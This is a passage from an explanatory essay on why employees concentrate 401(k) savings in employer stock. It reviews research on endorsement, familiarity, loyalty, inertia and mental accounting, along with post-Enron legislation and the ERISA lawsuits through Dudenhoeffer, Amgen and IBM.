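The 29% and 18% figures come from different companies, however, and companies that match in stock may attract people who already like it. Liang and Weisbenner (2002), in *Investor Behavior and the Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, could check this because they followed 994 companies over the 1990s. Across companies, they found a gap similar to Benartzi's. Employees put 23% of their contributions into employer stock where at least part of the match had to be in stock, and 15% where it didn't. Mitchell and Utkus report a larger gap for total holdings, with employer stock making up 53% of assets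 in plans where the employer directed its contributions into stock and 22% where employees could choose. Employees' own contributions accounted for 33 points of the 53%.

When Liang and Weisbenner compared the same company before and after a change in its match, the effect shrank to 1.6 percentage points and was only marginally significant. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects differences among the companies and their employees. But employees who cared about diversification would have sharply cut their own purchases of company stock after a switch to a stock match, and these employees did not cut them at all. Only 31 companies in the sample switched from a free choice to a required match in stock, and 33 switched the other way, so the endorsement effect could be somewhat larger than 1.6 points or could be zero.

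Employees also put a smaller share of their contributions into employer stock when the plan offered more options. Where a plan offered only employer stock and one other fund, they put an average of 59% into the stock. With three options they put in 36%, with four 26%, and with ten or more 13%. These figures are close to an equal split among the options.

Employees bought less of their employer's stock when their plan added other funds, even though the additions gave them no information about the company's prospects. Liang and Weisbenner estimate that five years after a plan went from five options to ten, employees had cut the share of their contributions going to employer stock by nearly nine percentage points. Splitting contributions equally among the options would have cut it by ten. Someone who puts a fifth of their savings into employer stock because the plan has five funds may have no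 opinion of the company. But the number of options explained only about a tenth of the variation between plans, so employees' beliefs could still explain much of the rest.

### How risky employees think the stock is

In 1999, Benartzi surveyed 1,095 investors about their employer's stock. Their ratings of its past and future performance had a correlation of 0.52, so ratings of the past accounted for about a quarter of the variation in expectations. The correlation was stronger among those who said they were very familiar with the company. If familiarity had given them better information, they should have relied less on past performance. But some of the correlation may come from general feelings about the employer, since a contented employee may rate everything about the company highly.

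The sample consisted of investors, so it was far from representative of people with 401(k) plans, many of whom take little interest in markets. Benartzi also questioned them near the end of a long rise in share prices, when optimism was common. But people who follow markets probably understand diversification better than most, so a random sample of employees might well have done worse on the question about risk, which only 16.4% of the investors answered correctly.

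In a 2002 survey for the fund company Vanguard, Benartzi, Richard Thaler, Stephen Utkus and Cass Sunstein asked a more suitable group, 501 plan participants, a similar question. PLANSPONSOR's *Enron Lessons Fail to Stick* describes a smaller telephone survey that April of 100 people who had held employer stock since before Enron's collapse. The table gives the answers from all three.

| Survey | Respondents | Employer stock compared with | Answer |
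|---|---|---|---|
| Benartzi, 1999 | 1,095 investors | The overall stock market | 16.4% thought employer stock riskier |
| Vanguard, 2002 | 501 plan participants | A diversified fund | 33% thought employer stock riskier |
| PLANSPONSOR, April 2002 | 100 holders of employer stock | A technology fund | 75% thought employer stock no riskier |
| | | A government bond fund | About a third thought employer stock no riskier |
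| | | A money market fund | About half thought employer stock no riskier |

Enron's collapse had been in the news for months when the two 2002 surveys took place, but only a quarter of the people in the telephone survey felt less comfortable about their own employer stock because of it. That survey left out anyone who had sold all their employer stock after Enron, so it probably understates how many people the news worried.

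The survey's last two answers are hard to reconcile. A money market fund holds very short-term loans and almost never loses value, while a government bond fund falls when interest rates rise. Anyone who thinks employer stock is as safe as a money market fund should also think it as safe as a bond fund. At least one respondent in six contradicted this, probably because they didn't know what one of the funds was. The survey therefore shows considerable confusion about funds as well as confidence in employers, so the figure of one half is only a rough guide.

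Recent surveys are much larger, but their main findings don't show whether employees think their employer's stock is safer than a fund. ThinkAdvisor's *Schwab* (2018) reported on a survey of 1,000 employees in equity compensation plans. Many held too much employer stock, although the vast majority said their investment accounts were regularly rebalanced. Fidelity's survey of more than 25,000 workers, released in May 2026 and described in the Miami Herald's *Fidelity study*, found that 61% expected employer stock to help pay for their retirement and 48% felt confident making decisions about it. The best evidence on whether employees think the stock is safer than a fund is more than twenty years old, and employees who lived through the 2008 market crash might answer differently.

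### What employees mean by risk

Economists usually measure a stock's risk by its volatility. Employees may have another definition in mind, but their answers would still be wrong. Someone saving for retirement might think of risk as the chance of losing half their money, or of ending up with less than an ordinary fund would have given them. A single stock is normally riskier than a diversified fund in these senses too, as the earlier figures on large losses and median outcomes showed.

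A more promising possibility is that employees were reporting how uneasy they felt. An employee knows the company's products and has met some of its managers, but is unfamiliar with most of the companies in a 500-company fund. Liang and Weisbenner cite experiments by the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, in which people treated familiar gambles as less risky than unfamiliar ones even when they thought the chances of winning were the same. An employee who feels this way about the company has a familiarity bias but may not have misjudged the odds.

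Employees' ratings of other companies support this explanation. According to Liang and Weisbenner, participants surveyed by Vanguard saw their employer's stock as safer than both a diversified portfolio and the stock of any other single company. The trade article *5 myths about company stock* describes surveys in which participants understood that a single stock is riskier than a stock fund, but still rated their own employer's stock as less risky than the fund.

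Familiarity can't fully explain employees' ratings of their employer's stock, because all employees are familiar with their own employer, but their ratings differed systematically. In the 2002 Vanguard survey, risk ratings followed the stock's past returns more closely than its volatility. Employees seem to have called a stock safe largely because it had gone up. If so, their high expectations and low estimates of risk mostly reflect a single favorable opinion of the company rather than two separate errors.

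Studies differ on how much employees respond to the stock's volatility when they invest. In the plans that Choi and colleagues studied, new members put less into employer stock when its price had swung more widely over the past year. Huberman and Sengmueller found almost no such response in their larger set of plans.

Some employees who called their employer's stock safe may have been right, because a company with steady customers and little debt can have a share price that moves no more than the market. But this can't be true of every company, because a fund's volatility is at most the weighted average volatility of its stocks, and it is lower unless the stocks are perfectly correlated. Most single stocks are far more volatile than a broad fund. Two thirds of the people in the Vanguard survey did not rate their employer's stock as riskier than a broad fund, and if they meant volatility,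 most of them must have been mistaken.

Real knowledge of a company would also help employees less than they might expect. Someone in sales may know that orders are strong but have no way of learning that the accounts are false, as they were at Enron.

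## Tests of loyalty and inertia

Surveys show that many employees think well of their employer's stock, but not that this is why they hold it. The same people may be attached to the company, or may never have changed their initial allocation. Two natural experiments help separate these explanations, because plan rules rather than employees' tastes created the differences they study. The first compares employees who could buy shares in their own business with employees who could buy shares only in a larger group. In the second, a retailer changed how it paid its matching contributions.

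### Single businesses and conglomerates

Cohen (2009), in *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice*, compared employees of stand-alone firms, which have one line of business, with employees of conglomerates, which own several unrelated ones. Employees of a stand-alone firm can invest directly in the business they work for through a 401(k) plan, while employees of a conglomerate can buy only shares in the whole group.

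Suppose an engineer feels attached to the factory where she works and wants to invest $100 in it. If the factory is an independent company, she can buy $100 of its stock. If it makes up a fifth of a conglomerate that also owns hotels and a bank, $100 of employer stock puts $20 into the factory and $80 into businesses she has no feelings about. Loyalty therefore gives her less reason to buy stock in the conglomerate than in the independent company.

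An employee who cared only about risk would hold more of her employer's stock at a conglomerate than at a stand-alone firm. A conglomerate's shares are already partly diversified, and their price depends less on the division that pays her salary, so she could hold more of them without taking more risk.

Cohen found that employees of stand-alone firms put 10 percentage points more into employer stock than conglomerate employees did, a 75% difference. These figures imply averages of about 23% at stand-alone firms and 13% at conglomerates.

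Stand-alone firms and conglomerates differ in many ways, so this gap alone is weak evidence of loyalty. Cohen also compared groups of employees likely to differ in loyalty, both across and within firms, and these comparisons supported the loyalty explanation too. The comparisons within firms are more convincing because colleagues are choosing whether to buy the same stock with the same past returns.

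*Inside Information and the Own Company Stock Puzzle* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2005) reports that an early version of Cohen's study also found that employees who moved from stand-alone firms to conglomerates reduced their holdings of employer stock. This makes it less likely that conglomerates simply attract people who don't get attached to employers.

Cohen estimated that loyalty costs employees nearly 20% of their retirement income. That is plausible for money invested over a whole career, but too high for savings made shortly before retirement. Over thirty years, the formula and volatilities from the first section give a loss of about 10% for someone who goes from 13% to 23% in employer stock. But employees' holdings are uneven, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the holding. If half the employees at each kind of firm hold none and the other half hold twice the average,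 the loss is about 16%.

### Other explanations for the gap

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp attribute Cohen's result to private information. They argue that pay at a stand-alone firm follows the share price more closely, so an employee who learns about her own prospects also learns about the stock. This makes the stock less risky for her than for an outsider, so she can rationally hold more of it.

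Their explanation depends on what employees learn about their employer. Without that knowledge, employees whose pay is closely tied to the share price have a reason to hold less employer stock, which would make Cohen's gap harder to explain. The tests in the previous section showed little sign of such knowledge in 401(k) plans, although they could have missed an informational advantage at some firms.

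Familiarity is harder to rule out. The engineer knows the factory but little about the hotels or the bank. She would prefer the factory's shares to the conglomerate's whether she is fond of the factory or just knows it well, so Cohen's main comparison can't separate loyalty from familiarity. An employee who has moved to a conglomerate may also know less about the new employer than about the old one.

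### Investors and their local telephone company

Familiarity can lead people to buy a company's stock even if they have never worked there. In *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, Huberman (2001) studied the shareholders of seven regional telephone companies that had provided local service in different parts of the United States since the breakup of AT&T in 1984. All seven traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so customers could buy stock in the other six as easily as in their local company.

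The seven companies served 47 states and Washington, D.C. In late 1996, the local company had more shareholder accounts than any of the other six everywhere except Montana. On average it had 63% more accounts than the next most popular company. The average account held about $13,800 in the local company, compared with $8,900 in the others.

These were large sums for ordinary households. Shareholders registered directly with BellSouth, one of the seven, held an average of about $16,000 in its stock. At the time, among American families that invested in stocks and had incomes between $50,000 and $100,000, the median holding in all stocks was $21,300.

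Share ownership by telephone company employees doesn't explain the pattern, because they received subsidised shares only through their 401(k) plans. A trustee held those shares for all of them and counted as one shareholder.

Private information doesn't explain it well either. As Huberman points out, people who know a company better should find as many reasons to sell its stock as to buy it. Yet in every state, the local company had at least as many accounts as the average of the other six. A customer might buy some shares as insurance against higher telephone bills, but would need far less than $14,000 worth. And since a local recession could hurt both the customer's income and the local telephone company, a cautious investor would have preferred the other six.

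Few people feel loyal to their telephone company, so Huberman's study is good evidence that familiarity can lead people to invest in a company even without loyalty. But he doesn't separate the two completely, because he thinks people are "optimistic about and charitable toward what they feel affinity with", and affinity is close to loyalty.

Huberman also describes an experiment by Kilka and Weber, who asked German and American business students to forecast returns on German and American stocks. Each group expected higher returns from its own country's stocks and was more certain about them. The two groups can't both have been right about which country's stocks would do better. Familiarity therefore seems to change people's forecasts as well as their comfort with a risk, so an employee who knows a company well may become too optimistic about it even without feeling loyal to it.

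### Measuring loyalty directly

Cohen inferred employees' loyalty from the group they belonged to rather than measuring it individually. According to Pendleton and Robinson's *Lack of diversification among employee stock owners* (2018), Benartzi did include employees' commitment to the company and found no significant effect.

Pendleton and Robinson tested several explanations at once in a British survey. Their respondents belonged to Save As You Earn, a scheme in which employees save monthly for three or five years and may then use the money to buy employer stock at a price fixed at the start, usually at a 20% discount. They can also take the cash, or buy the shares and sell them immediately. The analysis covered 943 employees who had bought shares and kept at least some. Of these, 22% had more than half their savings in employer stock, not counting their home and any pension from their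 employer.

Employees who agreed that they knew the company really well, a measure of familiarity, tended to have more of their savings in its stock. So did those who seldom or never reviewed their finances, which is a sign of inertia. Commitment to the company, measured by questions about identification and involvement, made almost no difference. Commitment and familiarity had a correlation of 0.44, so familiarity might have masked some of commitment's effect. But commitment still made no difference when Pendleton and Robinson left out the measures most closely related to it.

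They did find an effect of reciprocity, the feeling that one owes the company something in return for the share scheme. Reciprocity is a form of loyalty, but someone can feel obliged to keep discounted shares without being especially proud of the company, and a standard commitment scale would not measure that sense of obligation. Owning more stock might also strengthen the feeling, since employees who have built up a lot of stock through the scheme have more to be grateful for.

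Two other features of the surveys may help explain why their results differ from Cohen's. Everyone in the British analysis had already chosen to keep some shares. If loyalty mainly affects whether people keep any shares, comparing only those who did would miss much of its effect. Most respondents also scored high on commitment (the average was 3.9 out of 5), so there were few disloyal employees to compare them with.

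Loyalty might also differ more between companies than between colleagues. Cohen's comparison of firms would detect this, while an analysis that compares people in the same company would not. But Pendleton and Robinson found no effect of commitment even before they adjusted for differences between companies, so this is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ from Cohen's.

The evidence from individuals is mixed. In a French survey that Pendleton and Robinson cite, Caramelli and Carberry found that more committed employees had a stronger preference for investing in employer stock. All these surveys took place at a single point in time, and only about 3% of the people invited to the British one took part. Familiarity most likely accounts for a good part of Cohen's ten-point gap, and loyalty for some of the rest. Familiarity is consistent with that gap, the telephone study and the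 British survey, whereas the evidence for loyalty depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

An employee who invests in what they know usually ends up with the one company whose failure would also cost them their job. Some investors have defended the approach, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom Pendleton and Robinson quote. He thought it right to put fairly large sums into businesses one understands and whose managers one trusts, but he could search the whole market for them.

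### The retailer that changed its match

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2007), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, studied a large retailer that matched employees' 401(k) contributions. An employee who saved 5% of pay received another 3.5% from the company. Until March 2003 the company paid the whole match in its own stock, but employees could sell the matched shares immediately and move the money to other funds.

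From March 2003, employees who joined the plan had to choose where the match would go, just as they did for their own contributions. Existing members could also choose, but if they did nothing their match continued to go into employer stock.

The change did not affect how much employer stock employees could hold. Someone who wanted a fifth of their account in employer stock could have that under either rule, though under the old one they might have had to sell some matched shares. If employees had a target for their whole account, those who joined just before and just after the change should have held about the same amount. The table shows how the two groups divided their 2003 contributions.

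| Contributions going into employer stock | Joined in February 2003 | Joined in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own contributions | 23.2% | 19.9% |
| Match | 94.7% | 26.8% |
| Both together | 55.9% | 22.5% |

The total fell by more than half. Chance differences between two months' recruits are unlikely to have caused this, because Choi and colleagues found almost the same drop when they compared everyone who joined in the six months before the change with everyone who joined in the six months after. The groups were also similar in age and pay. The February group did not sell the extra shares later. At the end of 2003, employer stock made up 56% of their accounts, compared with 22% of the March group's.

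For a February recruit who saved 5% of pay, the match, paid in employer stock, would have made up 41% of total contributions. If she wanted only 22.5% of the total in that stock, she should have put none of her own money into it and sold nearly half of the matched shares. Instead, the average recruit kept the match and put 23% of their own money into the same stock.

### Inertia after joining

Inertia explains why employees kept the matched shares. At the end of 2002, 97% of sampled members had their entire match balance in employer stock. Long-standing members were no more likely to have diversified than recent ones, although they had more money at stake. By the end of 2004, nearly two years after existing members gained the right to redirect their future match, only 9% had done so.

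In April 2005 the company made a second change and began to invest the match in the same way as members' own contributions, unless they had chosen where the match should go. Among people who had joined before March 2003, the share of the match going into employer stock fell from 94% to 38%, and the share of all their contributions fell from 62% to 37%. Choi and colleagues found that almost nobody reversed the change, and employees did not buy more stock with their own contributions to make up for it.

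This second change is the clearest evidence of inertia because it concerns the same people. For years they accepted a match almost entirely in employer stock, then accepted one with less than half as much employer stock. Many would have switched back if they had been strongly attached to the stock or convinced that it was a bargain, and they would have acted before 2005 if they had thought it dangerous. Their existing shares stayed where they were, so employer stock still made up 81% of their match balances at the end of that year.

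Huberman gives an earlier example from Abbott Laboratories, a healthcare company that put all 401(k) money into its own stock until January 1996. It then added four other funds and allowed employees to move their savings. More than a year later, employer stock still made up 90% of the plan and received 68% of employees' regular contributions. Huberman attributes this to familiarity, but the retailer's experience suggests that inertia was at least as important.

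### Treating the two accounts separately

Inertia can't explain how the February recruits invested their own contributions. They had to choose an allocation when they joined the plan, so choosing less employer stock would have taken no extra effort. Choi and colleagues attribute their choice to mental accounting, the habit of deciding what to do with one pot of money without considering the others.

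Under the old rule, new members chose only where their own contributions would go, and they put 23% of them into employer stock. Under the new rule, they chose for both pots together and put 23% of the total into it. The average employee seems to have wanted about a quarter of whatever money they were allocating to go into employer stock. The range of choices was also similar. About half of the February group put none of their own contributions into employer stock, and about half of the March group put none of their total into it.

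Choi and colleagues considered several other explanations. One was that some February recruits wanted to offset the match by more than the plan allowed, since contributions to a fund can't be negative. On a generous estimate, this could explain about 21 points of the 33-percentage-point gap between the two groups. But if it did, many more people should have put none of their own contributions into employer stock before the change than put none of their total contributions into it afterward, and the proportions were about the same.

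Other recruits may not have known that the match went into employer stock. Choi and colleagues calculated that at least 92% of them would have had to be unaware of the match for this to explain the whole effect. They thought that implausible because the company often advertised the match. Some employees probably didn't know and others didn't think about it. Either way, few had decided to put more than half of their new savings into their employer's stock.

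The endorsement effect may explain why employees' own contributions to employer stock were slightly higher before the change, but it is too small to explain the rest. If the change had made the stock look much less attractive, existing members should have started selling it, but they did not.

The result covers one retailer, but it shows roughly how much inertia and mental accounting can matter when a company matches in stock. February recruits put 56% into employer stock, but the share was about 33 points lower when the company made new members choose. The remaining 23% must reflect extrapolation, familiarity, loyalty or private information.

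There is a small hint of reciprocity in the March group's choices. Most of them invested the match and their own contributions in the same way, but on average the group put seven percentage points more of the match into employer stock. Choi and colleagues raise the possibility that employees see the match as a gift and return the kindness by keeping it in the company's shares. If so, the effect on the whole account was modest. Had they invested the match as they did their own contributions, employer stock would have made up 19.9% of the total instead of 22.5%.

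### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations for large holdings predict different responses from employees when something changes. The table describes an employee who acts for only one reason, although most people probably have several. The third column covers a spin-off, in which the employee's division becomes a separate company and the employee receives shares in both it and the former parent.

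| Explanation | After high past returns | When the default changes | After a spin-off | On leaving the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Buys more | Restores the old holding | Favours the stock with the better record | Keeps the stock while it does well |
| Familiarity bias | Buys no more than before | Restores the old holding | Keeps both stocks | Keeps the stock for as long as the company feels familiar |
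| Loyalty | Buys no more than before | Restores the old holding | Sells the former parent and buys the new employer | Sells if the parting was bitter |
| Inertia | Buys no more, but lets the holding grow | Accepts the new default | Keeps whatever shares arrive | Keeps the stock |
| Private information | Buys only if prospects are better than the price implies | Restores the old holding | Trades according to what they know of each company | Sells as the knowledge goes out of date |

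Only extrapolation predicts that employees will buy more simply because the price has gone up. Recruits at the retailer put more of their own contributions into employer stock if they joined after it had done well. Inertia then preserved their choices. Those who joined in late 1998 and stayed were putting about 60% of their own contributions into the stock both in that year and in 2003. An employee's allocation can therefore reflect an opinion formed five years earlier that they may no longer hold.

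Only inertia would lead employees to accept a new default whether it raised or lowered their holdings of company stock, as the retailer's existing members did. Employees with any of the other motives would restore their old holdings if they noticed the change and it mattered enough to them.

A merger would separate inertia from both loyalty and familiarity. When a conglomerate buys a stand-alone firm, employees who act from inertia keep the conglomerate's shares if they receive them. Loyal employees have less reason to hold those shares because most of the money now backs other businesses, and employees who prefer the familiar have less reason because they know little about those businesses. A merger can't separate loyalty from familiarity, and Cohen's comparison has the same problem.

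A spin-off can separate the effects of familiarity and loyalty, because the new company's employees still know the former parent well but no longer work for it. Employees who prefer familiar stocks would keep the parent's shares, while those loyal to their employer would sell them and buy shares in the new company, unless they remained attached to the parent.

Departures could provide a similar test. Bob Gustafson, who retired from Procter & Gamble with all his savings in its shares, might have kept them out of familiarity, inertia or lasting affection for the company. Comparing retirees like him with dismissed employees who had similar savings and a similar need for cash would be more useful. If loyalty was the reason for holding the stock, the dismissed employees should sell more of it. Under the other four explanations, there is no reason for the manner of leaving to matter.

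## The Pension Protection Act and the lawsuits over employer stock

The main protection Congress gave employees after Enron was a right to sell their employer's stock. If inertia keeps many of them in the stock, that right won't change much on its own. Employees also sued, and some early suits brought large settlements, but the Supreme Court has since made such cases very hard to win. Even so, employer stock's share of 401(k) assets has fallen by three quarters since 1999.

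### The rules before Enron

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) is the main federal law on workplace retirement plans. It makes the people who run a plan fiduciaries, who must act only in the members' interest, invest prudently and diversify. ERISA also set the 10% limit on employer stock in traditional pensions, but it exempted profit-sharing plans and employee stock ownership plans. Congress left 401(k) plans exempt too when it authorized them in 1978, because nobody expected them to replace pensions, according to *Are Empowerment and Education Enough?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2005).

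A weaker limit did apply to 401(k) plans, which could not require employees to put more than 10% of their own contributions into employer stock. Companies could avoid this limit by setting up the stock fund as an employee stock ownership plan inside the 401(k), which was common. Under such a plan, employees with ten years of service could diversify a quarter of their employer stock at age 55 and half at 60. No rule limited how much of the match a company could pay in stock.

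### What Congress changed in 2002 and 2006

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, mainly a law on corporate accounting, also requires plans to give members 30 days' notice of any trading freeze lasting more than three business days. During a freeze that affects at least half the members, directors and executive officers may not trade employer stock that they received through their jobs. Congress was responding to public anger about Enron, but only about 7% of the fall in Enron's share price happened during its freeze.

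The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave employees rights to sell, which took effect from 2007.

| How the employee got the stock | When the employee may sell it |
|---|---|
| Own contributions | At any time |
| Employer contributions from 2007 on | After three years of service |
| Employer contributions before 2007 | After three years of service, but only a third in 2007, two thirds in 2008 and all of it from 2009 |

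Employees aged 55 or over with three years of service did not have to wait for the phase-in. Plans must also offer at least three other investment options and send quarterly statements with a notice that holding more than 20% in one company may leave an employee poorly diversified.

The Act has two large exceptions. It doesn't cover most plans at companies without publicly traded stock, or stand-alone employee stock ownership plans that take no employee contributions and no match. Members of those plans generally have only the older rights at 55 and 60.

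Under the 2006 rules, most Enron employees could have sold their matched shares years before they turned 50. But Gary Kemper, the Enron foreman, kept his even after he turned 50, when he already had the right to sell them.

### The caps Congress rejected

Choi and colleagues list 21 bills on employer stock in 401(k) plans that members of Congress introduced between late 2001 and mid-2005. Eighteen would have let employees sell the stock sooner. Five, all from 2001 and 2002, would have capped employer stock at 20% of 401(k) assets, but none came to a vote. Another bill would have let companies match in employer stock or offer it as an investment option, but not both. A bill from Senator Richard Durbin would have barred employers from contributing more stock to an account already holding over 30% employer stock until the employee signed a form acknowledging the risk. The House passed a milder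 bill in 2002 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. The 2006 Act closely resembles bills in committee in 2005.

The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of what a cap could have achieved. For someone whose whole wealth is in the account, holding 62% in employer stock for ten years costs about 31% of that wealth in certainty-equivalent terms, compared with about 4% for holding 20%. A cap would also have helped employees who never look at their accounts, as long as somebody sold the excess for them.

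In the discussion published with Choi and colleagues' paper, several economists disagreed about whether to go that far. Gregory Mankiw objected to policies that push people to behave like economists' models before anyone understands why companies and employees like employer stock. Alan Blinder replied that nobody with the slightest knowledge of finance would recommend putting a large part of one's wealth in employer stock. He favored a sensible default that employees with a good reason could override.

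William Gale, who called the 401(k) rules an accident of history, argued that Congress may reasonably attach conditions to these accounts because taxpayers subsidize them. One of his suggestions was to let employees buy employer stock only with contributions above some threshold, such as 7% of pay. That would protect a basic level of saving while still letting employees invest the rest in their employer's stock.

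Nellie Liang, who had worked with Brown on the earlier study defending matches in employer stock, made the best argument against restricting them. In her simulations, a match in a diversified stock fund beat a match in employer stock 81% of the time. But companies have little reason to offer a match in a diversified fund, and employees left to choose their own investments might do worse, as the earlier study found. A restriction would also mostly affect safer companies, and some companies might stop matching contributions altogether.

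These are good reasons to be careful about the match, but weaker reasons to oppose a cap on total employer stock, because a 20% cap would leave room for a modest match in stock. The main difficulty with such a cap is that it would have forced enormous sales at a company like Procter & Gamble, where employees held 91.5% of the plan in employer stock.

### The Enron, Lucent and WorldCom settlements

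Employees of all three companies sued under ERISA. They argued that the fiduciaries should have stopped offering or holding the stock, and that executives had misled plan members about it. The most important decision in such cases is usually the judge's early ruling on whether the complaint is good enough to proceed. If it is, the employees' lawyers can demand internal documents, and the defendants and their insurers often prefer to settle.

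In September 2003 a federal judge in Houston let most of the Enron case go ahead, including claims against Kenneth Lay. The plan's insurers and Enron's outside directors agreed in 2004 to settle for about $85 million. Northern Trust, the plan's former trustee, later paid $37.5 million, and Enron, which was bankrupt, accepted a claim of $356 million. Even if Enron's estate had paid that claim in full, the total would have been less than a quarter of the $2.1 billion the two plans lost on Enron stock in 2001.

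Lucent settled its employees' case for $69 million, about 8% of the loss reported by the end of 2001. WorldCom's employees received about $50 million. The settlements were large enough to worry other employers, but they replaced only a small part of the lost savings.

### The presumption of prudence

Fiduciaries at other companies often got suits dismissed by relying on a presumption that holding employer stock was prudent. A federal appeals court adopted it in *Moench v. Robertson* (1995), one of the decisions the Supreme Court later rejected, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides ESOP Fiduciary Duty Case* (2014). The appeals court reasoned that Congress had wanted employee stock ownership plans to hold employer stock, and that fiduciaries who sold it could be sued if the price then rose. In many courts employees could overcome the presumption only by showing that the company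 was in danger of failing.

*Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* ended the presumption of prudence. Employees of Fifth Third, an Ohio bank, alleged that its officers knew or should have known in 2007 that the bank's stock was overvalued and too risky. The stock eventually lost 74% of its value, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Rejects Special Presumption of Prudence for ESOP Fiduciaries* (2014). The bank argued that such a suit should fail unless there were extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to the company's survival. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. ERISA excuses fiduciaries of employee stock ownership plans from diversifying, but not from being prudent, so employees need not allege that the company was on the "brink of collapse", a phrase quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

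The Court also set out what a complaint must contain, and this part of the decision has mattered more than the part that seemed to favor employees.

Fiduciaries may generally rely on the market price, according to October Three's *Fifth Third Bancorp et al. v. Dudenhoeffer decided by Supreme Court*. Employees whose claim rests on public information must therefore explain why the fiduciaries should have distrusted that price. A claim that Lucent's published troubles made its stock an obviously bad investment would probably fail today, because investors had read the same news.

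If employees base their claim on inside information, they must name something the fiduciaries could legally have done instead. Selling the plan's shares on secret bad news is insider trading, so the realistic choices are to stop buying more or to make the news public. The employees must also show that a prudent fiduciary would not have expected the alternative to do the plan more harm than good. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court worded this test more strictly, asking whether a prudent fiduciary *could* have expected more harm than good. Under that wording, one reasonable ground for keeping quiet would defeat the claim.

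### Amgen, IBM and why employees rarely win

The Court applied the stricter wording in *Amgen v. Harris* (2016). Employees of Amgen, a drug company, alleged that it had hidden safety problems with its anemia drugs while its plans kept buying its stock. An appeals court thought the fiduciaries could have removed the stock fund without much harm. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing oral argument, because the complaint had too few facts to show that every prudent fiduciary would have had to agree.

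A simple example shows why this is so hard to prove. Suppose a plan holds $100 million of employer stock, secret bad news would lower the price by 20%, and members will buy another $5 million of the stock before the news comes out. Early disclosure would save the $1 million that members would overpay on their new purchases, but the $20 million loss on the shares they already own would only come sooner. If a sudden announcement permanently lowered the price by an extra 2%, the plan would lose another $1.6 million, more than the disclosure saved. Members who would have sold at the inflated price would lose too.

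So employees have a plausible case only if they can explain why delaying disclosure makes things worse. IBM's employees did so in *Jander v. Retirement Plans Committee of IBM*. They alleged that the company had concealed the losses of its microchip business, which it was trying to sell. They argued that a sale would expose the losses anyway, and that the longer IBM hid them, the more investors would distrust the company once they found out. An appeals court in New York accepted this argument in 2018. In 2020 the Supreme Court sent the case back without settling the question, and the appeals court reinstated its decision. IBM settled in 2021 for $4.75 million.

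Other appeals courts have rejected similar claims against BP after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and against Wells Fargo after its staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The IBM case is a rare exception, helped by the unusual fact that the planned sale made disclosure almost inevitable.

Employees of private companies have a better chance in lawsuits claiming that a stock ownership plan paid too much for the company's shares. The shares have no market price, so the fiduciaries have to defend their own valuation.

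### What employees did when they were free to sell

Before the 2006 Act passed, Choi and colleagues tested whether its approach would work. They studied five large companies that matched employees' contributions in employer stock and either relaxed their selling rules or let employees sell once they reached a certain age or length of service. The table shows how much of the match account stayed in employer stock.

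| Company | What employees could sell | What they still held |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% at age 45, 50% at 50 and all at 55, from 2002 | 76% at age 56, and at least 64% up to age 65 |
| B | With ten years of service, 25% at 50, 50% at 55 and 75% at 60 | Seldom below 90% between ages 50 and 65 |
| C | Half after ten years in the plan; earlier and larger rights for older staff | Over 90% for most employees, years after they became eligible |
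| D | Everything, from early 2002 | 84% almost two years later |
| E | Everything, from mid-2002 | About 90% under age 50, over 80% above it, 18 months later |

Complicated schedules of ages and percentages might have confused employees at companies A, B and C, but employees at D and E also sold little after those companies lifted every restriction. These companies kept paying the match in stock, so anyone who wanted to stay out of it had to sell repeatedly. The 2006 Act also left the match in stock in place, so their experience is a fair test of it. A change of default can do much more, as at the retailer in the previous section, where members accepted a new default that sharply cut new purchases of employer stock.

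### Whether news and education helped

Choi and colleagues treated the collapses of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, as a kind of lesson for employees elsewhere. They counted 12,047 newspaper stories and 1,927 television stories about the three companies between October 2001 and the end of 2003. Because people may react to a story days later, they gave each day a news score:

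(1 − d) × (N0 + d·N1 + d²·N2 + …)

N0 is the number of stories that day, N1 the number the day before, and so on. The number d sets how fast a story's weight fades. At 0.9, a story loses half its weight in about a week, and at 0.25, it loses three quarters by the next day. They then compared this score with employees' daily transfers into and out of employer stock at a large group of companies, adjusting for stock market returns and long-term trends.

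Employer stock made up 35.9% of these plans' assets just before Enron's troubles became public. Choi and colleagues estimated that the news lowered that share by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on how they counted stories and set d. Some of the companies didn't offer employer stock or restricted its sale, so the effect where employees could buy and sell it freely could have been as large as about six points. In separate data from two companies with unrestricted accounts, Choi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

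Liang thought the test was poorly suited to people who rarely touch their accounts. Only about one account in six had any transfer in 2002, so daily data could easily miss a slow response. Employees might also have redirected new contributions instead of moving old savings, but at the two companies with detailed records, the share of contributions going into employer stock kept rising.

Comparing new members in Texas with new members elsewhere avoids part of Liang's objection, because new members were making a choice anyway. Houston's main newspaper ran 1,122 stories mentioning Enron in six months, and many people there must have known someone who had lost savings. Yet at the two retailers compared, new members in Texas put no less into employer stock than those in other states. This makes a strong effect of personal exposure unlikely, although employees everywhere may have learned the same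 amount, which the comparison would not show.

Liang also questioned whether employees should have learned anything from three spectacular frauds, which are weak evidence about the risk at an ordinary company. Economists would not have wanted the success of Amazon and eBay to lead people to buy more of their own employer's stock either. This is a fair point about the odds of fraud, but Enron also vividly showed that a single stock is riskier than a fund, which most employees in the earlier surveys didn't believe.

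News coverage differs from teaching, and Choi and colleagues didn't run an education program. They relied on other researchers' randomized studies, which found that education had small effects. In the best known of these, Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez paid randomly chosen university employees to attend a benefits fair, and enrollment in the retirement plan rose only slightly. Because that experiment tested whether people save, and not how they invest, the evidence that classes wouldn't reduce employees' holdings of employer stock is indirect.

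### The fall in holdings since 1999

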